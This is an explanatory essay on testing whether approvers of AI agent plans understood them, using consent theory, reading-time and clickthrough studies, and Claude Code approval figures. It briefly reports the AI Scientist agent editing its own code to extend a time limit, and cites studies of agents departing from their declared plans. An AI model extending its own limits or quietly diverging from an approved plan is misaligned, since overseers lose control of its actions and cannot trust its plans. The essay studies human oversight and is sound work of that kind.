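# Measuring whether people understood the AI agent plans they approved

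## What an approval records, and what the approver should have understood

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Before starting, an agent often writes a plan describing the steps it intends to take, and a person accepts or rejects the plan. The agent may also pause during its work to show a permission prompt, which asks for approval of one action, such as running a command. The person who responds to the plan or prompt is the approver, and the system logs their click, signature or reply as the recorded approval. This record shows that someone said yes, but it takes a test to find out whether they knew what the agent was about to do.

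The question matters more for agents than for earlier software because users also delegate decisions about how to do the job. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, explain that agents usually have a large language model that interprets the user's goal and turns it into a step-by-step plan, and an action layer that carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. They call the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An approver sees the plan before it is carried out, and has to judge whether it serves the goal and what its steps will do.

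Companies that build agents rely heavily on the approver. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh reply that an approval prompt can give the appearance of supervision without the conditions that would make it work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, names two such conditions. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. A reject button gives the approver some control but does not improve their understanding.

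### What the log contains

Some recent designs for agent systems record far more than the approval itself. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that checks each action an agent requests against an organisation's rules and decides whether to allow it, deny it or require a person's approval. The service then records the request, the result of every rule, the version of the rules and an identifier that matches the request to its record. In *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that handle spatial data, the record of a human authorisation contains the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the version of the plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has a similar list and adds the approver's authority to decide.

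An auditor could use such a record to establish who approved which version of a plan, when, and what they were shown. The fields closest to understanding are "evidence viewed" in one design and "information presented" in the other, but both describe what was on the screen, and neither design has a field for what the approver understood from it.

### An example: the dental practice

Suppose the manager of a dental practice with several branches asks an agent to tidy the patient database for billing. The agent returns a plan with four steps:

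1. Merge duplicate patient records.
2. Email patients whose addresses look old and ask for new details.
3. Delete the records of patients with no visit in five years.
4. Copy the result to the billing company.

The manager reads the plan and approves it. The log now holds a name, a time, a plan version and the word "approved".

However, one branch kept its visits on paper. Its patients have records in the database but no visits, so someone who came in last month looks as inactive as someone who moved away years ago, and the agent will delete both records. The practice could recover the deleted records from an older copy of the database held by the billing company, but the last step overwrites that copy and makes the deletions permanent.

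Every field in the log is accurate, but the log would look the same if the manager had known about the paper branch and decided to go ahead anyway.

### Two senses of consent

Medicine has long had the same problem with signed consent forms. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue in their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that "informed consent" has two different meanings, which people routinely confuse.

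In the first sense, informed consent is something a person does. A patient gives it by authorising a treatment or a study intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order has assented, but has not used their own authority to permit anything. Someone who authorises an act takes on responsibility for what follows and gives someone else the right to carry it out, and Faden and Beauchamp hold that the person must also understand that they are doing this. A practice manager who believes that "approve" only opens a more detailed preview has not authorised the deletions, however well they know the database.

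In the second sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp also call this "effective" consent. The rules may require a disclosure, a witness, a waiting period or a minimum age. They mostly regulate the person seeking consent, because institutions can monitor that person's behaviour far more easily than a patient's thoughts.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought and detailed discussion with the surgeons, to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation in the first sense, but her consent has no effect in the second. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute that, as it stood when they wrote, treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have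 understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. Consent could also be valid when nobody had informed the patient, provided a reasonable person would have agreed if told.

The manager's approval is of this latter type. The right person approved the right version of the plan, which satisfied the practice's procedure, but the manager had no idea that current patients would lose their records. A receptionist at the paper branch might be in the twin's position, knowing exactly what the plan would do but having no authority to approve or reject it.

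The comparison with medicine has limits. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to treatment and research, and philosophers still dispute whether valid consent requires understanding at all. A patient also decides about their own body, whereas the manager decides about other people's records, and the manager's approval is not the patients' consent. The distinction still carries over, as does a way of using it. Faden and Beauchamp suggest that one set of consent rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer consents that lack substance. An organisation could compare two approval procedures in the same way, but only if it could tell which of its recorded approvals were given with understanding.

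### Receiving, reading, understanding and judging

A test has to distinguish several meanings of "informed." The manager receives the information when the plan appears on the screen, reads it when they go through the words, and understands it when they can work out what the steps will do to this database and these patients. Judging the plan well means reaching a decision that the facts support, which is separate from understanding it.

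Understanding does not even depend on receiving the information from the agent. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician about to undergo a familiar procedure could give well-informed consent with no disclosure. Likewise, the receptionist needs only to hear "no visit in five years" to see the danger. The manager can read the same words twice, define each one correctly, and still misunderstand the deletion because they picture only people who left long ago.

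The quality of a manager's decision doesn't reliably show whether they understood the plan. Suppose one manager knows about the paper branch and approves anyway, reasoning that those patients can fill in a new form at their next visit. That may be a bad decision, since a new form will not restore a treatment history, but it is an informed one. Now suppose another manager, unaware of the danger, rejects the plan because they dislike sending patients emails. The records are safe, but only by luck. A measure that counted only decisions would credit the second manager with understanding the plan, and not the first.

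Asking approvers how well they understand does not establish whether they do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% rated their understanding of agent behaviour as full and 24.3% as partial, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk it through, described partial understanding or none. The two groups answered in different formats, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the researchers warn that self-assessed understanding usually exceeds actual understanding. Among the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. These figures describe perceived understanding and reported reading, not measured understanding, which is what approvers show they know when tested.

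### Listing the material facts

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), effective approval requires assessing each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipating unintended outcomes, following the multi-step plan, and keeping in mind the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions. Few approvers could do this for every detail, and a tester cannot ask about every detail. Only the material facts need this scrutiny, meaning facts about the plan that could change a reasonable approver's decision. Consent rules have long relied on this idea. The American drug regulations of 1966, which Faden and Beauchamp quote, required "a fair explanation of all material information", and a definition they cite from the teaching of medical ethics covers the nature of the intervention, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives.

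For an agent's plan, six questions bring out most of what matters.

| Question | Answer for the dental plan | Where an approver could find it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | An accurate patient list for billing | The manager's own request |
| Who and what does the plan affect? | Patients with duplicate records, old-looking addresses or no logged visit in five years, including current patients of the paper branch | The plan text for the groups; branch staff for the current patients |
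| What cannot be undone? | The emails, once sent; the deletions, once the copy overwrites the billing company's older version | The billing company |
| What does the plan assume? | That no logged visit means no visit; that records which look like duplicates belong to one person | Branch staff; a sample of the records |
| What happens if a step fails? | Unknown: the agent might stop, retry, or go on to delete from a half-merged database | The agent's settings, or a trial run on spare data |
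| What are the alternatives? | Mark records as inactive instead of deleting them; enter the paper visits first; keep a separate backup | Staff who know the database |

Approvers already weigh several of these matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% were more likely to grant a permission when its scope was clearly bounded, 67.3% were less likely to grant one that did not fit the task, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. Their interviewees also cared whether an action could be reversed. The question about failed steps is easier to overlook. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. An approver who had seen only the planned experiments would have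 had no reason to expect that.

To decide whether a fact belongs on the list, the tester can suppose it were otherwise and ask whether a reasonable approver might then decide differently. By this test, the copy's file format doesn't belong, assuming the billing company can open it, but the overwriting of the older version does. Some facts become material only in combination. Deleting old records is ordinary housekeeping, a branch that keeps paper files is a nuisance, and a copy that replaces last month's copy is routine. Together they mean that the practice permanently loses the records of people it is still treating. The list should include that consequence as a separate item, because an approver could know all three facts without connecting them.

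The tester should write the list, with the correct answers, before testing anyone. A list written after an accident will centre on whatever went wrong, and a list revised after the answers are in will tend to lose the items that people missed. It also helps if someone other than the approver writes the list, preferably with a person who knows the data, since the manager would have left the paper branch off and then scored full marks.

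The right-hand column of the table matters when interpreting the results, because several of the most important answers are not in the plan text. An approver who misses a fact that the plan stated plainly has failed to read or understand it, but a low score on facts they could have learned only by phoning the billing company mainly reflects a deficient plan.

### When the agent departs from its plan

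An agent may depart from even a complete plan. If it later shortens five years to three, or starts the deletions without merging first, an approver who answered every question correctly understood the plan but not what the agent did.

Developers who work with agents often treat the plan as an account of what the agent did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Many put real effort into plans, drafting them jointly with the agent, questioning its choices and breaking large tasks into small ones. When the work came back, five participants used the plan as a stand-in for what the agent had done, which the researchers describe as a belief that the plan is a "faithful proxy" for the agent's working. One of the five said of the agent's activity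 after the plan, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had started writing detailed specifications and task lists because checking every step was too slow, expecting that the model could then "blindly follow" them.

The habit saves a lot of work, since a plan is much shorter than the code it leads to. But the developers were unlikely to notice when an agent departed from its plan, because they rarely watched it work. Some knew this risk from experience, and one said that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Others described plans too vague to determine what the agent would do. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T, where the agent builds the stop without ever asking how long it should last. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the tasks were small, so the interviews show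 that the habit exists among skilled users but not how common it is.

Experiments give weak support to the assumption that agents keep to their plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs, using four language models and eight plan settings. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and check the patch. They call such a plan "advisory" because the model chooses each action from its current context and nothing forces that action to match the plan. One model, Devstral-small, followed the phases in order but added others of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average. However, these plans came from the agents' designers, and no approver had seen them.

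*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the approver's situation, because the agents it tested wrote the plans themselves. The researchers gave each plan back to the agent as guidance and counted a run as faithful if every checkable step appeared in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. Across three models and four sets of tasks, 12% to 68% of runs were faithful. (Their summary gives 22–45% for three of the task sets, but their detailed results for one of those, software repair, are 12–25%.) Agents followed longer plans much less often. On simulated household tasks, roughly 37 to 50% of runs were faithful when the plan had four or five steps, about the size of the dental plan, and 5 to 21% were when it had six or seven.

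Part of that decline occurs because a longer plan has more steps to miss. The measure is also rough, since the automatic checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. A departure from the plan need not do harm either. For example, an agent that finds a locked door should try another. All three models were open-weight, and the leading commercial agents may well do better. Still, the results are poor enough that an approver should not assume an agent will follow its plan without some evidence about that particular agent.

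Builders can also enforce a plan. Oota and colleagues tested a version in which the software itself stepped through a fixed plan, so the steps always ran in order. Even then, the agents completed every step within their budget in only 54 to 73% of the household tasks. For the dental practice, an enforced plan would rule out an unexpected deletion rule, but it would not determine what state the database is in if the run stops halfway.

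One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing and saw the agent do another. A second practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Measuring understanding therefore calls for checking the approver's answers and the log of the agent's actions separately, each against the version of the plan the approver saw. If the plan is to delete records after five years without a visit, and the manager answers that correctly, the answer is still right even if the agent breaks the plan by deleting records after three.

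## What approval rates and reading times can show

An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers understand what they approve can start with data it already has. The log of answers gives an approval rate. The system may also store the time between request and answer, whether the approver opened the details, and any standing permissions that let the agent act without asking. These data are easy to collect and come from real work, so approvers are not adjusting their behaviour for a test. However, the data record only what approvers did, not whether they understood the plan.

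### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has published approval rates for its coding agent, Claude Code, which until recently asked users by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%.

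Many users have also told the agent to stop asking for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without a prompt. The rules are often broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% letting the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

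An approval rate leaves out everything the agent does under standing rules that let it act without asking. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 900 of them under such rules, and the user approves 97 of the remaining 100. The approval rate is 97%, but the user was never asked about 90% of the agent's actions. The organisation should therefore report the share of actions that reached a person alongside the approval rate. A new rule can also change the approval rate even if the approver's judgement stays the same. If the rule removes the safest prompts, the remaining ones are riskier on average, and a careful approver will reject a larger share of them.

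*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Because the collection includes only incidents, it can't show how often turning off prompts leads to harm.

Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click through "reflexively". It published the figure when it announced that an automated check would take over most approvals by default, so it had a commercial reason to present manual approval as weak. It also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would approve too. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence for its interpretation, because most of them approved a planted dangerous command.

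The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users are more engaged, since someone who rejects four plans in ten is not pressing "approve" by reflex every time. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject one because they want a smaller change, prefer another method or forgot to mention a requirement. The manager who rejected the dental plan only because of the emails would count towards the 39%. We also can't learn anything from this rate about the 61% of plans that users accepted.

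Rejections of single actions are hard to count for a different reason. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to try another way to do the task after a refusal. One objection may therefore appear in the log as several rejections, or as a rejection followed by approval of an action with much the same effect.

Users can also object by interrupting the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. A log that counts only answers to prompts would miss these interruptions, so some users who had only changed how they supervise would appear to be supervising less.

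### The arithmetic of an approval rate

Even a complete log of prompts and answers would leave the main question open. Let *b* be the share of items that are faulty, meaning that the approver ought to reject them. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of faulty items the approver does reject, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of sound items they reject. Approvals consist of the sound items that pass and the faulty ones that slip through:

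approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *h*)

The organisation knows the left-hand side of the equation but usually none of the three quantities on the right. Suppose 1% of prompts are faulty, or 100 in 10,000. Very different approvers can then have the same 97% approval rate.

| Approver | Faulty prompts rejected | Sound prompts rejected | Prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault and is slightly too cautious | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 (about 2%) | 9,700 |
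| Rejects 3% of prompts at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 (3%) | 9,700 |
| Rejects only harmless commands that look strange | 0 of 100 | 300 of 9,900 (about 3%) | 9,700 |

When faults are this rare, the approval rate depends mostly on how often the approver accepts sound items. Catching every fault instead of none would lower the rate by only one percentage point, and a small change in the approver's caution could hide that difference.

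The same problem affects the figure for plans. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were faulty, the 390 rejections could include all of the faulty plans, 39 of them, or none.

A rising approval rate also does not show that approvers have become careless. An approver who always catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 2% of sound items would approve about 93% of items when 6.4% are faulty, and about 97% when a better agent reduces the faulty share to 1.3%. These approval rates match Anthropic's earlier and later figures. The company has not published the fault shares, so the example shows only that the rate could have risen without any change in the users.

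An organisation can sometimes identify a poor approver from their approval rate if it learns from another source what share of the prompts were faulty. An approver can't have caught more faults than the number of prompts they rejected, so the share of faults they caught is at most (1 − approval rate) / fault share. If an audit found that 10% of the prompts were faulty, someone who approved 97% caught at most 30% of the faults. If 3% or fewer were faulty, the same person could have caught every fault.

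### What people do when they can click through

Researchers have had more success with direct records of whether people open and read what they agree to. Much of this work concerns software licences, privacy policies and app permissions, where a click often has legal force whether or not the person read the terms.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how often people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. They used January 2007 records from a research company's panel of American households, who had installed a program that recorded each web page they visited and how long they spent there. They selected 66 companies that published their licence agreements but did not make buyers click through them. Since they could not tell who intended to buy, they tried several definitions of a shopper. Of 120,545 visits to software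 retailers in which the visitor viewed at least two pages, 55 included a look at the licence. Of 5,509 visits that reached the checkout, five did. The published version (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) covers 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, and reports that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence.

Most people who opened a retailer's licence cannot have read all of it. In the 2009 version, half spent 29 seconds or less on it. Bakos and colleagues estimate that the average licence, at 2,277 words, would take 8 to 10 minutes to read at 250 to 300 words a minute. Even at the faster speed, a person could read only about 145 words in 29 seconds.

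The shoppers might still have learned the terms elsewhere, as an approver might learn about a plan from a colleague. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular websites likely to discuss licences or software quality. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found only three shoppers who had opened pages with information about licence terms.

A record of whether the approver opened the details of an agent's plan supports a similar inference. If the deletion rule appears only in a collapsed panel that the manager never expanded, the manager did not read the rule there. This record is more informative than the approval itself, but an opened panel shows only that someone clicked on it.

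In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018), 543 participants signed up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. They could join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did. Everyone had to go through the terms of service page, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on it, and 93% agreed to the terms. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Any attentive reader should have noticed these clauses, but 98% of participants missed them.

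Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). Surveys had suggested that this age group was more concerned about privacy. Of the participants, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms under which they owed the company a kidney or other "redundant organ". Some may have read the clause and agreed anyway, since nobody could enforce it and they believed they were only evaluating a website before its launch. The acceptance rate may therefore overstate how many people missed the clause.

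These rates should not be applied to agent plans. A shopper cannot negotiate a software licence and will probably never need to know what it contains, whereas the practice manager is responsible for the database and can ask for a different plan. The studies do show that nearly everyone can agree to a text after reading almost none of it, even when it contains something outrageous.

Research on cookie banners shows how much the design of a request can change people's answers. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People were more willing to accept tracking when they had two options than when they had to allow individual uses of cookies, and fewer than 0.1% allowed everything when the boxes were unticked by default. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, used a browser extension to vary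 the banners at random as people browsed. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even with no manipulative design, and hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance more than any other manipulative design tested. If an organisation's approval rate changes after it moves the "reject" button, the change shows the effect of the button's position, but not whether people understand the request any better.

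People can also read a request without understanding it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that Android users then saw before installing an app, which listed everything the app could do. They surveyed 308 Android users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. They also asked 25 other users, in person, to install a coupon app and talk through what they were doing. Of the 24 they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it.

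The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight got them all right. Those who said they had looked at permissions averaged 30.3% correct, compared with 18.6% for the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half contained at least one correct option. But some mistakes were serious. For a permission to make phone calls, under the heading "Services that cost you money", almost as many people thought the app could charge their credit card as knew that it could place calls.

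### Habituation

In Felt and colleagues' study, ten people knew about the permissions but did not look at them, and three of those ten said they used to look. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location until she found that a great many did. This is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. The researchers note that around 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so the warning did little to distinguish risky apps from ordinary ones.

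Habituation can spread from one kind of request to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that varied in three features. Users were less likely to agree when polite wording and button labels stressed that the choice was voluntary. They accepted more readily the more the dialog looked like a software licence, which the researchers attribute to years of having to accept licence screens before continuing. This happened even though users of a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most people. An approver may likewise bring habits from cookie banners and software updates to their first agent prompt.

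Practitioners who use agents described the same change in themselves in the study by Salerno and colleagues, saying that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when under pressure. The researchers warn that a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust in the agent. Any system that uses past approvals to decide which actions it can stop asking about may therefore stop asking about actions that users approved only because they were tired.

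Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the change in records of behaviour rather than in interviews. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public software projects over about seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are far below Anthropic's, partly because many reviews end in comments without a verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

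In January, people reviewing code in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of those written by people. By June, they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than human ones, so greater leniency towards everyone alone doesn't explain the shift.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers with good evidence for trusting the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But comments often point out problems, so better code would also attract fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Approvals did track a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against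 steady improvement in the agents. That evidence is limited because each reviewer's experience increases with the date.

### The minimum reading time

Response times can show that an approver did not read all of the text, if they answered faster than anyone could read it. Evaluators can check this by dividing the number of words by a reading speed and comparing the result with the time the approver took.

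Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a meta-analysis by Brysbaert, covering 190 studies and 17,887 people, that puts average adult reading speeds for non-fiction between 175 and 300 words a minute. At those speeds, a 600-word plan takes between 2 minutes and 3 minutes 26 seconds to read. To avoid accusing faster readers of not reading the plan, an organisation could double the upper figure to 600 words a minute and set the limit at one minute. A manager who approves the plan after 20 seconds would have needed to read 1,800 words a minute to finish it, and at 300 words a minute would have read only the first 100 words.

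Timing has to start when the text first appears. Some agents display a plan line by line as they write it, so a user may have read most of it before the "approve" button becomes active. The approver may also have seen an earlier version, or helped to write this one, as many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. The test should then count only the new words. A fast answer also can't rule out understanding gained elsewhere, as with the receptionist at the paper branch.

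The test also works on totals. Someone who approves forty 600-word plans in an hour would have had to read 24,000 words, which takes 80 minutes at 300 words a minute. Checking the total catches an approver who leaves each plan open long enough to read it but has several open at once. The organisation must count overlapping periods only once, so three plans open for the same ten minutes count as ten minutes of reading, not thirty.

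The test is almost useless for permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Anyone can read those words in a second or two, but approving the request authorises whatever code the script contains, so an approver could easily pass the test without knowing what the code will do. In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

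A long response time is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have been in a meeting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, while comments became fewer and shorter. The researchers suggest that the code waited longer in a queue but got less active attention.

Average reading times can be even more misleading, because a few people who leave a page open can raise them. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's first NameDrop study, the average time on the terms of service was 51 seconds, but the median was 14 seconds. An organisation should look at the share of decisions made in less than the minimum reading time, which a few long absences will barely affect.

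Longer reading times can still be a clue about a group. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reported that NameDrop participants who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Some of those who refused had presumably found the clauses, but the time difference doesn't show who had.

### Scrolling, mouse movements and gaze

Better records can remove some of the uncertainty about long reading times. The system can log whether the plan was in the active window, how far the approver scrolled, and whether they used the mouse or keyboard. Scroll records can also give strong evidence that an approver did not read part of a plan. If the last step of the dental plan never appeared on the screen, the manager did not read there that the agent would overwrite the billing company's copy. Mouse activity is weaker evidence, because many people read without touching the mouse, and people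 can move it while thinking about something else.

An eye tracker can record which lines the approver looked at and for how long. It can distinguish ten minutes of looking at the plan from ten minutes away from the desk, and may show that the manager never looked at the deletion rule. People may also look at only part of a text, even when it is short and directly in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which people who saw a 451-word policy on the screen looked at it for close to a minute. At 300 words a minute, reading it all would have taken about a minute and a half.

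This kind of monitoring intrudes on the people being observed. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that logs kept for accountability can themselves become surveillance. Tracking the eyes of every employee who approves a plan would be hard to justify outside a short study with volunteers.

Even perfect gaze data would not show whether the manager understood the plan, since the manager could look at the deletion rule for a long time and still be wrong about whom it affects. In their observed sessions, Felt and colleagues used a simpler method, asking participants what had been on the permissions screen once they had passed it. Some of those who had just pressed the button could remember only "Download and install".

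## Testing understanding with questions

An organisation can find out what approvers understood by asking them questions about the plan and marking their answers. Medical researchers have the most experience with such tests. Since about 1980 they have quizzed patients on clinical trials the patients had agreed to join. Their results show how much people miss and how much the score depends on the questions.

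### What patients knew about the trials they joined

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of patients, or parents answering for a child, to estimate the share who understood each part of what they were asked to agree to.

| What the test covered | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
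|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Voluntary nature of taking part | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Uncertainty of success | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Naming at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment used for comparison) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation (choosing each patient's treatment by chance) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

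About a quarter did not know they could leave the trial when they liked, and nearly half could not name a single risk.

The share of approvers who understood every material fact about a plan can be lower than the average share who understood each fact, because different people may miss different facts. Suppose 75% of approvers know each of four material facts. If knowing one fact had no bearing on knowing the others, only about 32% would know all four (0.75⁴). The share could be as high as 75% if the same people knew all four, or zero if a different quarter of approvers missed each fact. An organisation should therefore report both the result for each fact and the share of approvers who knew them all.

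The form of the question also made a difference. In studies with open-ended questions, fewer participants knew the trial's purpose, that it was voluntary or that they could withdraw, and fewer could name a risk. The studies differed in other ways too, which may explain part of the gap. Tam and colleagues suggest that closed questions may overestimate understanding, because people can pick an answer without putting anything into words. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, points out that a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. The distinction matters for approvers because the practice manager doesn't get a list of possible consequences to choose from before pressing "approve".

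Tam and colleagues found that trial participants' understanding did not improve over thirty years, despite many attempts to make consent better. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain or that researchers put too little effort into explaining them. The analysis may also have missed a modest improvement.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 questionnaire studies and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It adds little independent evidence, since 12 of the 14 studies also appear in the earlier analysis, but it shows how widely results vary. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies. Only 7% of participants in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali understood the side effects, whereas everyone did in one group of Italian neurology patients, who could look up the answers in the consent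 form. Because results vary this much, an organisation can't judge its approvers by comparing their scores with a published average. It would need to compare them with scores from the same questions, asked under similar conditions.

### Knowing the words but missing the meaning

Some patients can repeat the facts about a trial but misunderstand its purpose. They believe the researchers designed it to give each participant the best treatment, when its main aim is to learn something that may help future patients. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Tam and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as being unaware that success was uncertain. They found that 62.4% of participants did not have it, which implies that more than a third did.

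In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018) tested 15 pregnant women in Galway, Ireland, who had joined a trial of the drug metformin for gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. Fourteen knew that chance had decided their treatment, and all 15 knew that they might get no direct medical benefit. Yet 13 agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven best for their condition, and the other two were unsure. Researchers who already knew that would have no reason to compare the drug with a placebo, so the women had learned that the trial was randomised without seeing what this implied.

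Some of these answers may have been more reasonable than the marking suggests. Atal and colleagues consider two explanations: doctors in several other countries already used metformin for this condition, and some women may have thought the question referred to the usual care that everyone in the trial received.

The practice manager could make the same kind of mistake by learning the five-year rule without understanding who it would affect. They might also assume the agent has checked each step against the practice's real patients, when the plan describes no such check. Questions about the wording would not reveal either mistake.

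### How the questionnaires work

Atal and colleagues used a version of the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC, which cancer researchers in Boston introduced in 2001. The first part measures actual understanding by asking people to respond to statements about the trial with "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". A correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the score is the average. The second part measures perceived understanding by asking people to rate how well they understood 14 topics on a scale from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts one from the average rating and multiplies by 25 to convert it to a scale from 0 to 100.

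On the first score, someone who answers "unsure" every time gets 50, and someone who tosses a coin between "agree" and "disagree" also gets 50 on average. The Galway women's average of 72.4 is therefore only about 45% of the way from 50 to a perfect score, though it could easily be misread as knowing nearly three-quarters of the material.

People also tend to agree with statements put to them. A Japanese version of the QuIC, described in *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, therefore includes four statements among its 16 that people should disagree with. The Galway results suggest this precaution is necessary. All 15 women answered the same six statements correctly, and the right answer to each was "agree". None gave the right answer, "disagree", to two others. A habit of agreeing may have made the women look better informed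 than they were on the first six statements and worse informed on the other two. It can't explain every answer, though, because 13 of the women correctly disagreed with a statement that they would have to stay in the trial.

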